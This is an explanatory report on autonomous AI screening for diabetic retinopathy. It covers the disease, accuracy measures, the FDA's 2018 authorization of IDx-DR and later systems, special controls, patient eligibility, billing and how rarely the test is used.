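# Autonomous diabetic retinopathy screening and what it shows about full diagnostic autonomy

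## Diabetic retinopathy screening and what "autonomous" means in it

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes does to the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Doctors screen for it in people who have noticed nothing wrong with their sight. Since 2018, when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized a system named IDx-DR, American clinics have been able to use software for part of this screening. The software reads photographs of the retina and issues a result without a clinician looking at the photographs first. Such systems are usually called "autonomous", and IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, is the standard example of a machine that diagnoses on its own.

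### The disease

High blood sugar injures the smallest vessels of the retina first. Their walls bulge into tiny pouches called microaneurysms. Later the vessels bleed and some close, which leaves patches of retina short of blood. New vessels may then grow, a stage called proliferative retinopathy. These new vessels bleed easily into the gel that fills the eye, and scars can pull the retina away from the back of the eye. Diabetic macular edema is a swelling, caused by leaking fluid, of the central part of the retina, which gives sharp vision. It can begin at any stage of retinopathy. About 1 in 15 people with diabetes will develop macular edema over time, according to the National Eye Institute's *Diabetic Retinopathy*.

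The early stages of retinopathy usually have no symptoms. A small hemorrhage away from the center of the retina doesn't affect reading vision, though it shows in a photograph. Even people whose retinopathy already threatens their sight may have no symptoms, which the American Diabetes Association's *Retinopathy, Neuropathy, and Foot Care* (2026) gives as a main reason to screen. The other reason is that treatment works. In a large trial of laser treatment for proliferative retinopathy, 15.9% of untreated eyes suffered severe vision loss, compared with 6.4% of treated eyes. Doctors now also inject drugs that block the growth of new vessels and reduce the swelling.

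In the United States, 9.6 million people had diabetic retinopathy in 2021, and it threatened the vision of 1.84 million of them, according to the American College of Physicians' *More than a quarter of diabetes patients have diabetic retinopathy, study estimates* (2023). Retina Today puts the number of adults with retinopathy worldwide at about 103 million.

### Why people miss the examination

The American Diabetes Association advises people with type 2 diabetes to have their eyes examined when they are diagnosed, because their blood sugar may already have been high for years. People with type 1 can wait five years. After the first examination, the usual interval is a year, or up to two years for someone with clear examinations and well-controlled blood sugar.

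Many people do not keep to this schedule. The US Office of Disease Prevention and Health Promotion's *Increase the proportion of adults with diabetes who have a yearly eye exam* reports that 66.0% of adults with diagnosed diabetes had an eye exam within a year in 2023, barely up from 64.8% in 2019. NCQA's *Eye Exam for Patients with Diabetes*, a quality measure for US health plans, shows that the share in 2022 was about half in commercial and Medicaid plans and about 70% in Medicare plans. ReachMD's *US Diabetic Retinopathy Care Cascade Shows Major Drop-Offs* (2026) describes a review of 46 US studies that found a median of 59.4% for screening every two years, but the studies ranged from 15.5% to 78.7%, so the median means little by itself. The review also found that, among people whose photographs showed retinopathy, a median of 70% did not know they had it.

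The lack of symptoms keeps people away from screening. *Barriers to Regular Eye Examination in Individuals with Diabetes* (2026) reports that, among patients at a diabetes center in Jordan who had never had an eye examination, 62% thought they didn't need one while they had no symptoms, and 56% said their doctor had never mentioned it. American patients in focus groups reviewed in *Interrogating a framework for diabetic retinopathy screening adherence* (2026) mentioned cost, clinics that were hard to reach, and distrust.

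The way care is organized is also an obstacle to screening. A family doctor typically manages the diabetes, but the eye examination requires a separate appointment with another professional, who may be a long drive away. In *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*, Krogh, Ørskov and colleagues (2026) describe this split in Denmark, which is why they tried putting a camera in the family doctor's clinic.

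### Grading, and the threshold for referral

Researchers grade retinopathy on the ETDRS scale, which takes its name from the Early Treatment Diabetic Retinopathy Study, a trial of laser treatment. The levels are labels in order of severity, and the distances between the numbers carry no meaning. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, match the levels to the advice that the American Academy of Ophthalmology gave at the time:

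| ETDRS level | Severity | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| 10–20, no macular edema | None or mild | Yearly follow-up |
| 35–47, no macular edema | Moderate | More frequent follow-up |
| 53 or higher, or macular edema at any level | More than moderate | Immediate evaluation |

The threshold for the US autonomous systems falls between the first and second rows. "More than mild diabetic retinopathy" (mtmDR) means level 35 or higher, or macular edema, in at least one eye. A patient just over the threshold and a patient close to blindness therefore get the same result, a recommendation to see an eye specialist.

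Other programs grade on a simpler five-step international scale and use a different threshold for disease. Krogh and colleagues counted any retinopathy, even the mildest, as disease. Accuracy figures from two studies are comparable only if both studies used the same threshold.

Macular edema is harder to grade from photographs because the swelling shows up as a thicker retina. Specialists measure that thickness with optical coherence tomography (OCT), a scan that shows the retina in cross-section. In the 2018 trial, 19 participants had edema at the center of the macula on OCT, but expert graders working from stereoscopic photographs identified it in only 6 of them.

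### A screening result and an eye examination

Reading a retinal photograph is not a full eye examination. NCOA's *What Is Diabetic Retinopathy* describes a comprehensive examination, in which the eye doctor tests vision, the pupils' response to light and eye movement. The doctor also measures the pressure inside the eye, inspects the front of the eye through a slit lamp, and dilates the pupil with drops to see the retina. Much of this is to check for diseases other than diabetic retinopathy, which are also more common in people with diabetes. According to the National Eye Institute, people with diabetes have nearly double the risk of the most common type of glaucoma and are two to five times as likely to develop cataracts.

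IDx-DR looks for none of this. The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, warns that patients should not rely on the system to detect any other disease, including glaucoma. The federal rule for this class of software, in eCFR's *Diagnostic Devices*, requires manufacturers to state on the label that the device "provides a screening diagnosis only". The Danish study gives an idea of what a narrow test can leave out. Of 183 patients whom ophthalmologists re-examined, 96 had some finding unrelated to retinopathy, though the count includes vague signs as well as confirmed glaucoma and cataract.

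The wider examination is not necessarily better at detecting retinopathy. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who looked directly into the eye detected 33%, 34% and 73% of the disease found by the ETDRS standard. The American Diabetes Association accepts FDA-approved software as an appropriate way to screen, but it also says in the same chapter that photographs are no substitute for a dilated examination, which it recommends at the start and then yearly or as an eye doctor advises. It does not fully explain how a patient with a negative software result should follow both recommendations.

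### Measuring accuracy

To score a screening test, researchers compare its results with a reference standard, an independent diagnosis that they treat as the truth. Suppose that a clinic screens 1,000 people and 100 of them have mtmDR. The counts here are invented:

| | Has mtmDR | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flags | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Software clears | 10 | 810 | 820 |
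| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test clears, here 810 of 900, also 90%. Both are calculated within the table's columns, but a patient who has a result needs the figures calculated within its rows. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the chance that a flagged person has the disease, here 90 of 180, or 50%. The negative predictive value (NPV) is the chance that a cleared person does not have it, here 810 of 820, or about 99%.

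So a test that is right nine times in ten on both kinds of patient is wrong about half of the people it flags. The healthy group is nine times as large, and a tenth of it equals nine-tenths of the sick group. With *p* for the share of people who have the disease,

PPV = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)).

If *p* rises from 10% to 25%, the PPV of the same software rises to 75%. Real studies show the same pattern. In the IDx-DR trial, about 24% of the participants analyzed had mtmDR, and the PPV was 73%. In the Danish study, which tested different software and counted images instead of patients, under 6% of images showed disease, and the PPV was 31%. Specificity was about 90% in both studies.

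A table of this kind leaves out patients whose photographs are too poor to read. They get no disease result and so appear in none of the four cells, which is why researchers separately report imageability, the share of patients for whom the system returns a disease result. The table also doesn't show uncertainty about the correct diagnosis. The two Danish specialists disagreed on about 5% of images over whether there was any retinopathy, and Krogh and colleagues left those images out of the accuracy calculation.

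### Six steps, and who does them

A screening visit has six steps: choosing the patient, taking the photographs, checking their quality, reading them, issuing a result and acting on it.

| Step | Conventional screening | Remote reading by human graders | Autonomous system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose the patient | Treating doctor, or the patient books | Primary care clinic | Primary care clinic, within the limits of the label |
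| 2. Take the photographs | Eye-clinic staff, unless the eye doctor examines the retina directly | Primary care staff | Primary care staff |
| 3. Check their quality | Eye-clinic staff or eye doctor | Graders, usually after the visit | Software, during the visit |
| 4. Read them | Eye doctor | Graders | Software |
| 5. Issue a result | Eye doctor | Graders, in a report to the clinic | Software |
| 6. Act on it | Eye doctor and patient | Primary care clinic, eye clinic and patient | Primary care clinic, eye clinic and patient |

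In conventional screening in Denmark, for example, the patient has a 20-minute appointment at an eye clinic, where staff test vision and eye pressure, give the drops and take two photographs of each eye. A retinal specialist reads the photographs within a few days and writes a report, and patients who need more care get a phone call. In the United States, the eye doctor often does steps 2 to 5 in one visit, looking directly at the retina.

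Remote reading moves the camera to primary care, but people still read the images. Bonilla-Escobar, Atta and colleagues (2026), in *Factors associated with loss to follow-up after point-of-care diabetic retinopathy examination*, studied a program that served 75 primary care clinics in Pennsylvania, 35 of which had cameras. Clinic staff took the pictures, two ophthalmologists graded them and settled disagreements by consensus, and a report went to the doctor who had ordered the examination. This arrangement spares most patients a separate trip to an eye doctor without needing software to read the images.

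An autonomous system changes steps 3 to 5 and their timing. With IDx-DR, a member of the clinic's staff takes two photographs of each eye and sends them to a server. If the photographs are too poor, the software reports this within seconds and the operator can try again. If repeated attempts fail, the output is "insufficient quality", and the patient needs a retest or a referral. Otherwise, the result comes back during the visit as either mtmDR detected or not detected. The clinic still has a lot to do around the software. Bonavitacola (2026), in *AAO 2026*, reports that when the hospital group Mass General Brigham put AI cameras into 20 clinics, staff had to find out which clinics had enough patients with diabetes, connect the cameras to the hospital's computer systems, and make sure that eye doctors would accept patients the software flagged.

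### What the word covers

Abràmoff and colleagues define autonomy as a use that "removes the requirement for review by human experts", meaning review of the retinal images. Hanhart, Celi and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, add two limits: the physician's review is absent at the point of care, and the purpose is to find people who need a specialist, who then makes the final diagnosis. An autonomous system therefore issues a screening result without a clinician reviewing the images first, whereas a clinician must interpret an assistive system's output before there is a result. Most software for age-related macular degeneration, another retinal disease, is assistive.

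Product names and paper titles don't reliably show whether a system is autonomous. Krogh and colleagues call their Danish screening "AI-assisted", but the primary care staff judged only whether the photographs were good enough and then passed the software's finding on to the patient, so the system was autonomous by the definition above. A physician may still see an autonomous system's result, but doesn't have to interpret the retina. The FDA's summary describes IDx-DR as working "without physician assistance", and also instructs physicians to review its results and advise patients about referral.

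"Autonomous" here describes the quality check, the reading and the result. Whether that justifies the phrase "full diagnostic autonomy" depends largely on what a diagnosis includes. If it is only the reading and the result, the software arguably does all of it, much as a laboratory analyzer does with blood that a nurse has drawn. If it also includes deciding whom to test, getting a usable picture and following up a positive result, people are still involved before and after the software. A physician may also want to call the software's output a referral decision, because it is a yes or no about one disease at one threshold. One way to try to settle such disputes is to use a published autonomy ladder, which ranks systems by how much of a task they do without a person. The other is to examine how much the result depends on the people at each step.

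## The FDA authorization of 2018 and the systems that followed

IDx, a company in Coralville, Iowa, asked the FDA on January 12, 2018 for permission to sell IDx-DR in the United States, and the FDA granted it on April 11. IDx used the De Novo pathway, which is for new low- or moderate-risk devices with no comparable device already on the market. In its announcement, the FDA (2018) described IDx-DR as the first device it had authorized to give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image or the result. Medical practices with no background in eye care could therefore use it.

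### The review, and what was "first"

FDA's review of IDx-DR took 89 days. FDA took 220 days to decide on iPredict-DR, the newest of the later systems, going by the dates in FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification*, even though its maker only had to show that it was equivalent to IDx-DR.

Part of the explanation is that IDx-DR had a Breakthrough designation, which IDx (now Digital Diagnostics) announced in February 2018, according to the company's *FDA to expedite review of LumineticsCore® (formerly known as IDx-DR)* (2018). To qualify, a device must offer more effective treatment or diagnosis of a life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating condition. It must also meet one of four other criteria, such as having no approved alternative. FDA staff then advise the company intensively on its device and evidence, and review the application faster. The device must still meet the agency's standards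 for safety and effectiveness, according to FDA's *Breakthrough Devices Program*.

The 89 days also don't include the work before the filing. IDx funded its trial in 2017, and Medicine Iowa, a University of Iowa magazine, reports that the company and the FDA spent years discussing the system. One topic was imageability, which matters more without a human reader because software could look very accurate by giving no result for the difficult eyes.

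The FDA's claim of a "first" in 2018 covers only devices that the FDA had authorized, not screening programs in other countries. Software of this kind was already on sale abroad, where IDx-DR has been available in Europe since 2013, according to Medicine Iowa. EyeArt already had approval in Canada and Europe when it became the second system to reach the American market, the American Academy of Ophthalmology reported. These earlier approvals don't show whether clinics abroad let the software clear patients without a human reader or used it to assist one.

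Medicine Iowa makes a different claim, that the 2017 trial was the first to prospectively assess the safety of an autonomous AI system in patient care. This may well be right, but the magazine belongs to the university whose researchers developed the system.

### A new type of device

A De Novo decision lets one product onto the market and also creates a device type that later products can join. The FDA named this one "retinal diagnostic software device" and gave it the number 21 CFR 886.1100. The definition in the eCFR covers prescription software with an "adaptive algorithm" that evaluates images of the eye to screen for "retinal diseases or conditions". Unlike IDx-DR, the device type isn't limited to diabetic retinopathy. The definition also doesn't require the software to work without a clinician. These systems are autonomous because each manufacturer tested an autonomous product and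 asked to sell it.

The type is in class II, the middle of three classes. Class I devices, like eye charts, must meet only general controls, such as registration, good manufacturing practice and honest labeling. Class II devices must also meet special controls that the FDA writes for each type. Class III devices usually need full premarket approval.

Software errors in a "moderate risk" device can still cause serious harm. In its decision summary for IDx-DR, which Innolitics reproduces, the FDA rated the software a "major level of concern". The FDA (2024) put the software of AEYE-DS, a later system, in the equivalent category because a flaw could seriously injure a patient through wrong or delayed information. Such a device can be in class II because the FDA thinks that special controls will limit these risks.

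A company that wants to sell a similar system can now seek 510(k) clearance. It must show that its product has the same intended use as a device already on the market, called the predicate, and that any technical differences raise no new safety or effectiveness issues. It must also meet the special controls, which took effect well before they appeared in the Code of Federal Regulations in January 2022. By then the FDA had cleared EyeArt and an IDx-DR update under the new device type.

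### The special controls

The FDA listed three risks for this type of device. A false positive can lead to unnecessary procedures, a false negative can delay examination or treatment, and an operator can fail to supply photographs that the software can use. The decision summary matches each risk with controls:

| Special control | False positives | False negatives | Unusable photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
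| Software documentation and hazard analysis | Yes | Yes | – |
| Clinical testing | Yes | Yes | – |
| Operator training | – | – | Yes |
| Human-factors testing | – | – | Yes |
| Protocol for software changes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Labeling | – | Yes | Yes |

The software documentation must describe the algorithm fully, explain how the camera affects performance, and set minimum image specifications. For IDx-DR, each photograph needs at least 1,000 by 1,000 pixels. The documentation must also address failures unrelated to reading the retina. Because IDx-DR depends on a remote server, IDx had to plan for malware, attacks that block the service, and component failures that produce a wrong patient report.

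Clinical testing must take place "under anticipated conditions of use". For IDx-DR, this meant testing in primary care clinics with operators who had never photographed an eye. A test on good photographs from an eye hospital would have been easier to pass, but the FDA would have learned less from it about how the system would perform in the clinics that were going to buy it. The manufacturer must report sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values, with confidence intervals, and must not treat several samples from one patient as independent without good reason. A person's two eyes tend to resemble each other, so 400 eyes from 200 people provide less information than 400 eyes from 400 people, and an analysis that ignores this makes the results look more certain than they are.

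The clinical data must also show how much the result varies with the operator and the camera. IDx tested this with three operators and two cameras of the same model, repeating the whole procedure ten times on each of 24 people. The software could read 235 of the 240 sets of photographs. It gave the same answer every time for 23 people, and for the other person one answer differed from the rest.

To address the risk of unusable photographs, the manufacturer must supply a training program and test whether people who have taken it can operate the device. IDx-DR's operators took a single four-hour course before the trial. According to the FDA (2026), iPredict-DR's operators train themselves for at most half an hour. IDx aimed for newly trained operators to get four good photographs from at least 80% of the patients who completed the procedure, and it reported 96%.

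According to the FDA's summary, IDx's plan treated taking the photographs as the critical task and set no comparable target for what staff do with the result. The FDA recognized that people might misinterpret a result, but it relied on training and a user manual to prevent this. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later manufacturer's usability tests of AEYE-DS, in which about 15 novice operators per camera also had to interpret the software's output correctly.

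The protocol for software changes addresses the risk that an update makes the device less accurate. The manufacturer must define in advance what size of change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and a change that large requires a new 510(k) submission.

Labeling must explain how to take good photographs, summarize the trial and warn against using the device for other diseases. It also has to tell clinics that patients need follow-up care. IDx-DR's label is fairly specific about this:

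- After a positive result, the clinic should refer the patient immediately.
- If the software gives no result, the clinic should immediately retest or refer the patient.
- After a negative result, the clinic should strongly encourage the patient to test again at an appropriate time.

The three risks the FDA listed are all failures of the test itself. The FDA did not list the risk that nobody acts on a correct positive result, which leaves the patient no better off than a false negative. Labeling is the only special control that addresses this problem, and it only gives advice. No special control requires the manufacturer to measure how accurate the device is once clinics are using it, or how many referred patients see an eye doctor.

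### The FDA's benefit-risk argument

The FDA saw access to screening as the benefit. People who don't visit an eye doctor could have their retinas checked in primary care, and some of them would get treatment in time to save their sight. The FDA weighed this benefit against several risks, all of which it judged to be small.

Direct physical harm is minimal because the device works with a standard retinal camera. The main risk is a false negative. The FDA argued that retinopathy progresses slowly and that the doctor will recommend another screening, so a later test can catch what the first one missed. Patients should also keep seeing an eye doctor about other conditions, who will find some of the missed cases. False positives lead to an eye examination, which people with diabetes should have every year anyway.

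The camera is safe and retinopathy usually progresses slowly, whatever patients do after screening. But clinics can count on slow progression only if they exclude patients whose disease may advance quickly. The FDA excluded pregnant women, for example, because retinopathy can advance very rapidly during pregnancy. The rest of the argument depends on patients returning for their next screening or seeing an eye specialist when referred.

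A rough calculation shows how much the second screening depends on attendance. Let *s* be the sensitivity of the test and *r* the share of missed patients who return for another test. If the two tests err independently, the share of people with the disease whom screening still has not found after two rounds is

(1 − *s*) × (1 − *r* × *s*).

IDx-DR's sensitivity in the trial was 87.4%, so of 1,000 people with the disease it would miss 126 the first time. If all of them returned, about 16 would remain undetected after the second test. If only half returned, about 71 would. The FDA's announcement suggests that half is not a pessimistic figure, because it also put the share of patients who skip the yearly visit to the eye doctor at about 50%. (A test at the family doctor's may of course be easier to attend, which is the whole idea.)

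Even these numbers are probably too favorable. They are based on the assumption that the second test is independent of the first, but in IDx's repeat study the software nearly always gave the same result for the same person. That consistency is good in a measuring instrument, but it means that if the software misses disease in an eye, it will probably miss it again unless the eye has changed. A second test therefore helps mostly when the disease has gotten worse in the meantime. Slow progression makes a delay less dangerous, but it also makes the retina more likely to look much the same a year later.

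The trial gives some support to the FDA's position. IDx-DR flagged every participant at ETDRS level 43 or higher, so the retinopathy it missed was close to the threshold, and it would have had a good chance of catching those patients if they had returned after their retinopathy got worse. The macular edema results support the position less well. The software missed 3 of the 19 participants whose OCT scans showed edema at the center of the retina, and edema can threaten sight at any stage of retinopathy.

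The other safeguard is the ordinary eye examination. The FDA claimed only that "some percentage" of missed patients would have another examination. The argument for the device's safety therefore relies partly on patients seeing an eye doctor, although the argument for its benefits is based on patients who don't. Both arguments can hold: a patient who never sees an eye doctor loses little from a false negative, since they realistically would not have been tested otherwise, while a patient who goes every year gets a second look.

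The argument is weakest for patients who would have gone to the eye doctor but skip the visit because of a negative result. The result might encourage this, because it comes with advice to rescreen in 12 months. The FDA's summary contains no estimate of how many patients respond this way. It's also unclear how much their retinopathy care suffers, given how much retinopathy eye doctors missed in the earlier studies that Abràmoff and colleagues cite. But these patients would also miss a check for glaucoma, which the software cannot replace.

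The FDA's advice on these examinations was inconsistent. Its decision summary refers to an annual eye examination, but in its public announcement the FDA told patients they would still need a complete examination at 40, at 60 and whenever they had symptoms. A patient without symptoms who followed only the announcement could go from 40 to 60 without a complete examination.

The reasoning about false positives has a similar gap. Of the 238 trial participants whom IDx-DR flagged, 65 did not have the disease by the reference standard. A false alarm may only bring the next visit forward for a patient who already sees an eye doctor every year, but a patient who doesn't has to find the time and money for an extra trip. The FDA also mentioned "alarm fatigue", where people see so many false alarms that they start to ignore the real ones. That would undermine the referrals that the benefit depends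 on.

None of this means the FDA was wrong to authorize the device. A test that finds most of the disease is clearly better than no screening, as long as patients who test positive get treatment. But that argument depends on the whole system of care, and the trial tested only the steps up to the software's result. The application also contained no specific information on patients' perspectives, even though the safety argument depends heavily on what patients do.

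### The systems that followed

As of August 2026, the FDA had authorized eight versions of four products under the new type, according to Innolitics' *PIB · Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Device*. The agency cleared none in 2025 and one in 2026.

| Date | System | Camera | Photographs per eye | Possible outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | IDx-DR | Topcon NW400 | 2 | mtmDR detected, not detected, or insufficient quality |
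| August 2020 | EyeArt | Canon CR-2 AF and CR-2 Plus AF | 2 | For each eye: mtmDR and vision-threatening retinopathy, each positive, negative or ungradable |
| June 2021 | IDx-DR update | Topcon NW400 | 2 | As in 2018 |
| June 2022 | IDx-DR v2.3 | Topcon NW400 | 2 | As in 2018 |
| November 2022 | AEYE-DS | Topcon NW400 | 1 or 2 | mtmDR detected, not detected, or insufficient quality |
| June 2023 | EyeArt v2.2.0 | Both Canon models and Topcon NW400 | 2 | As in 2020 |
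| April 2024 | AEYE-DS | Topcon NW400 or handheld Optomed Aurora | 1 (optionally 2 with the Topcon) | As in 2022 |
| July 2026 | iPredict-DR | iCare DRSplus | 2 | mtmDR detected, not detected, or insufficient quality |

The 2021 and 2022 clearances still use the name IDx-DR instead of LumineticsCore. Eyenuk, of Los Angeles, makes EyeArt. AEYE Health and iHealthScreen, which makes iPredict-DR, are in New York.

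Every clearance covers particular cameras. Software trained on photographs from one camera model may do worse with another, so a manufacturer that wants to add a camera has to supply evidence for it. AEYE Health made its 2024 submission to add the handheld Aurora. The software used the same algorithm as the 2022 version, and the company ran studies to show that it also worked with the Aurora's photographs. A handheld camera could make screening possible in places with no room for a tabletop machine, and taking only one photograph per eye gives the operator fewer chances to make a mistake.

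The other systems report only mtmDR, but EyeArt also gives a separate result for vision-threatening retinopathy, which the FDA (2023) defines as severe or proliferative retinopathy, or macular edema. A clinic can use this second result to decide who needs an appointment soonest.

The IDx-DR updates are smaller and have less evidence behind them. For the 2021 version, the company moved the instructions for taking photographs from a printed guide onto the screen. The FDA summary in Innolitics shows that it submitted software tests and a usability study, but no new clinical data. For v2.3, it replaced the part of the software that judges image quality. According to Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*, the company tested this version on photographs from the original trial. Sensitivity and specificity barely changed, while the share of patients with a disease result fell from 96.4% to 95.2%. Testing on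 stored photographs is a reasonable way to compare two versions, but it can't show how operators in a clinic would respond when the new version rejects a picture.

In the same documents, the manufacturer describes the output of IDx-DR as both detection of diabetic retinopathy and a "referral decision", so a physician could read the result as either a diagnosis or a decision to refer.

Devices that the FDA considers "substantially equivalent" can differ in accuracy. The FDA accepted iPredict-DR with a sensitivity of 85.6%, a little below the figure for IDx-DR, though the two results come from separate trials with different patients and cameras. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues, some of whom work for AEYE Health, consider any sensitivity under 90% too low. That threshold favors the company's own product, AEYE-DS, which scored 92% or 93% in the three studies they report.

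They also argue that the first two systems, IDx-DR and EyeArt, have had little success in practice. They say the two together accounted for less than 0.1% of diabetic retinopathy screenings in the United States several years after the FDA authorized them, even though insurers were paying for the test. They blame the need for several good photographs, the frequent use of eye drops and the reliance on tabletop cameras. As competitors, they have every reason to stress these faults, and their explanation leaves out other possible causes, such as the work of fitting a new test into a busy clinic.

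## Choosing which patients are screened

The accuracy figures for IDx-DR come from a trial whose participants had to meet strict entry rules, and they apply only to similar patients. In an ordinary clinic, someone has to check that each patient meets those rules before taking any photographs.

### Who fits the label

The FDA authorized IDx-DR for adults who have a diagnosis of diabetes and have never had a diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy. The trial's participants were all 22 or older. According to the decision summary in Innolitics, the labeling is for "stable visually asymptomatic patients", so people who have noticed a problem with their sight don't qualify. In its 2018 announcement, the FDA listed who should not have the test:

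- people with persistent vision loss, blurred vision or floaters
- people who have had laser treatment, surgery or injections in the eye
- people with known macular edema, severe or proliferative retinopathy, a blocked retinal vein, or radiation damage to the retina
- pregnant women

A yearly test is too slow for pregnancy. The American Diabetes Association cites a review of 18 studies of women who had diabetes before they became pregnant, in which existing retinopathy that had not yet reached the proliferative stage got worse at a rate of 31 per 100 pregnancies. It recommends an eye examination before pregnancy and another in the first trimester. (Women whose diabetes begins during pregnancy don't appear to face this risk.)

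Retinopathy can also worsen at first when blood sugar falls quickly, so the association advises doctors to check the retina when they intensify treatment, for example with a drug like semaglutide. The word "stable" in IDx-DR's labeling may be meant to exclude patients in this situation, but the FDA's summary doesn't define the term.

EyeArt's label excludes only people with an earlier diagnosis of *more than mild* retinopathy, according to the insurer Anthem's guideline *Retinal Telescreening Systems* (2025). Someone with known mild retinopathy can therefore be screened with EyeArt but not with IDx-DR.

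IDx-DR can't check any of these conditions because it receives only the photographs, which don't show whether a patient is pregnant or has recently developed blurred vision. The software may well detect retinopathy that an eye doctor has already diagnosed, but its output would be the same as for a new case. A clinic's record system can check age and the diabetes diagnosis. It is less reliable for previously diagnosed retinopathy, because that diagnosis may be in the files of an eye clinic that never sent a report.

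### Three patients

Suppose that a clinic tests three people with type 2 diabetes using IDx-DR, and that the software reads all their photographs correctly.

Maria is 58 and sees well. Her last eye examination, three years ago, was normal. She fits the software's label, and she is better off with the test than without it, whatever the result. If the software flags her, she has a good reason to see a specialist, and if it doesn't, she can test again in a year.

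Robert learned two years ago that he had mild retinopathy, then moved and never found a new eye doctor. Mild retinopathy is below the screening system's threshold, so the correct result is "not detected", and the clinic tells him to come back in 12 months. But the American Diabetes Association recommends that people with any level of retinopathy have a dilated examination by an ophthalmologist or optometrist at least once a year. Robert was already overdue for that examination, and the screening result gives him a reason to think he doesn't need it.

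If Robert's retinopathy had been moderate, IDx-DR would have flagged it and the clinic would have referred him, which would have been safer. But the result still wouldn't show whether his disease had gotten worse, because the software gives the same output for everything above the threshold.

Denise has had blurred vision in one eye for a week. Her photographs correctly show no retinopathy. The cause could be a cataract or a swing in blood sugar, but it could also be a retinal detachment that began outside the photographed area, which is an emergency. She needs to see an eye doctor soon, but she might wait if she gets a negative result.

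A negative result is also less reliable for patients with symptoms. In the trial, about 4% of negative results were wrong. If half of the patients with blurred vision had mtmDR (a hypothetical figure, about twice the share in the trial), about 12% of their negative results would be wrong at the same sensitivity and specificity.

### What a negative result leaves out

Maria still hasn't been checked for glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve that people often don't notice because it usually damages side vision first. IDx-DR needs two photographs of each eye, and one is centered on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye and where damage from glaucoma often shows. A human grader who saw a suspicious disc could mention it in the report, but IDx-DR has no output for glaucoma.

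This is partly a limit of the product rather than of the photographs. In *Using AI to Advance Equity in Eye Care* (Steinzor and Armstrong, 2026), Grayson Armstrong of Massachusetts Eye and Ear describes federally funded work that uses AI to screen retinal photographs for both diabetic retinopathy and glaucoma. Still, a photograph can't measure eye pressure or side vision.

A patient whose result is "more than mild diabetic retinopathy not detected" may still have mild retinopathy, glaucoma or a cataract, but could easily think their eyes are fine. Clinic records can reinforce the mistake, because the test satisfies a quality measure called "Eye Exam". The records may show that the patient's eye examination is done for the year, even though nobody has checked for anything except retinopathy. Anthem accepts photographic screening as an alternative to retinopathy screening by an eye professional,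 but warns that it doesn't replace a comprehensive examination.

The American Diabetes Association takes a similar position in its 2026 standards, published on December 8, 2025 (American College of Physicians, *ADA's Standards of Care for 2026 released*, 2025). It accepts FDA-approved AI only if the program has a way to get patients a timely comprehensive examination when they need one. It also says the benefits and best use of this kind of screening have not been fully determined.

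IDx-DR's label doesn't require patients to have had the full first examination that the association recommends, so a clinic could use the software on someone diagnosed with diabetes last week. A patient who followed the association's advice would have had at least one full examination before being screened by the software, and that examination would probably have found any established glaucoma. But many of the people the software is supposed to help have skipped that examination.

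### How clinics decide whom to test

IDx-DR is a prescription device, so a physician has to order the test. A clinic can do this with a standing order, a written instruction that lets staff test every patient who meets set criteria without asking the doctor each time. At Stanford, the criteria were diabetes, no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy and no retinopathy examination in the past 12 months (Rahmati, Smith and colleagues, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*). Staff can find these patients by searching the records, but they have to ask patients about blurred vision.

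Quality measures give clinics a reason to look for these patients. NCQA changed its eye-exam measure for health plans to count results from autonomous software, according to *A reimbursement framework for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, whose authors have ties to the maker of IDx-DR.

Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for people over 65, has a similar measure for doctors that covers patients aged 18 to 75. According to MDinteractive's *2026 MIPS Measure #117*, a patient with diagnosed retinopathy needs an examination by an eye care professional during the year, while for other patients any retinal examination that year or the year before is enough. The measure therefore gives a clinic no credit for testing Robert with software alone. It also gives no credit for testing a 78-year-old, although IDx-DR's label has no upper age limit.

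Clinics bill for the test under code 92229, which took effect in January 2021. The code covers retinal imaging for "detection or monitoring of disease". This is broader than IDx-DR's label, because monitoring normally means following a disease that a doctor has already found. Anthem, however, covers the test only for yearly retinopathy screening.

Medicare at first let its regional contractors set the price. The American Academy of Ophthalmology's *Medicare Carrier Underprices New AI Screening Code* reports that several of them paid $54.51, while the contractor for Kentucky and Ohio paid less. Medicare then set a national rate of $45.36, while private insurers negotiated a median of $127.81, according to Harvard Public Health. AEYE Health put the average payment in 2025 at about $45–55, compared with about $17–18 when people read the photographs remotely.

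Clinics don't necessarily profit from the higher payment, because companies generally charge them subscription or license fees. If a clinic paid a hypothetical $10,000 a year, it would need about 220 tests a year at the Medicare rate, or about 78 at the private median, to cover the fee, before paying for the camera or staff time. A small clinic whose patients mostly have public insurance could struggle to do enough tests.

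### How many patients get the test

The largest count comes from the electronic records of 62 US health care organizations. *Study examines the use of AI–based detection of diabetic retinopathy* (Hutton, 2024) reports that 3,440 of the 4,959,890 patients with diabetes in those records between 2019 and 2023 had a test under code 92229, or 0.07%. The study itself gives 0.09%, presumably because it left out patients whose records ended before the code existed.

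Use wasn't growing, either. The rate was 58 per 100,000 patients with diabetes in 2021 and 58.6 in 2023, while remote reading by people nearly tripled.

These figures probably understate AI's share of screening. Only 4.2% of the patients had any of the eye-imaging codes the researchers looked for, partly because eye doctors often examine the retina without photographing it. Among patients who had one of those codes from 2021 on, 2.2% had the AI test. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues' estimate that the first two systems account for less than 0.1% of screenings may therefore be too low, if they based it on a share of all patients with diabetes.

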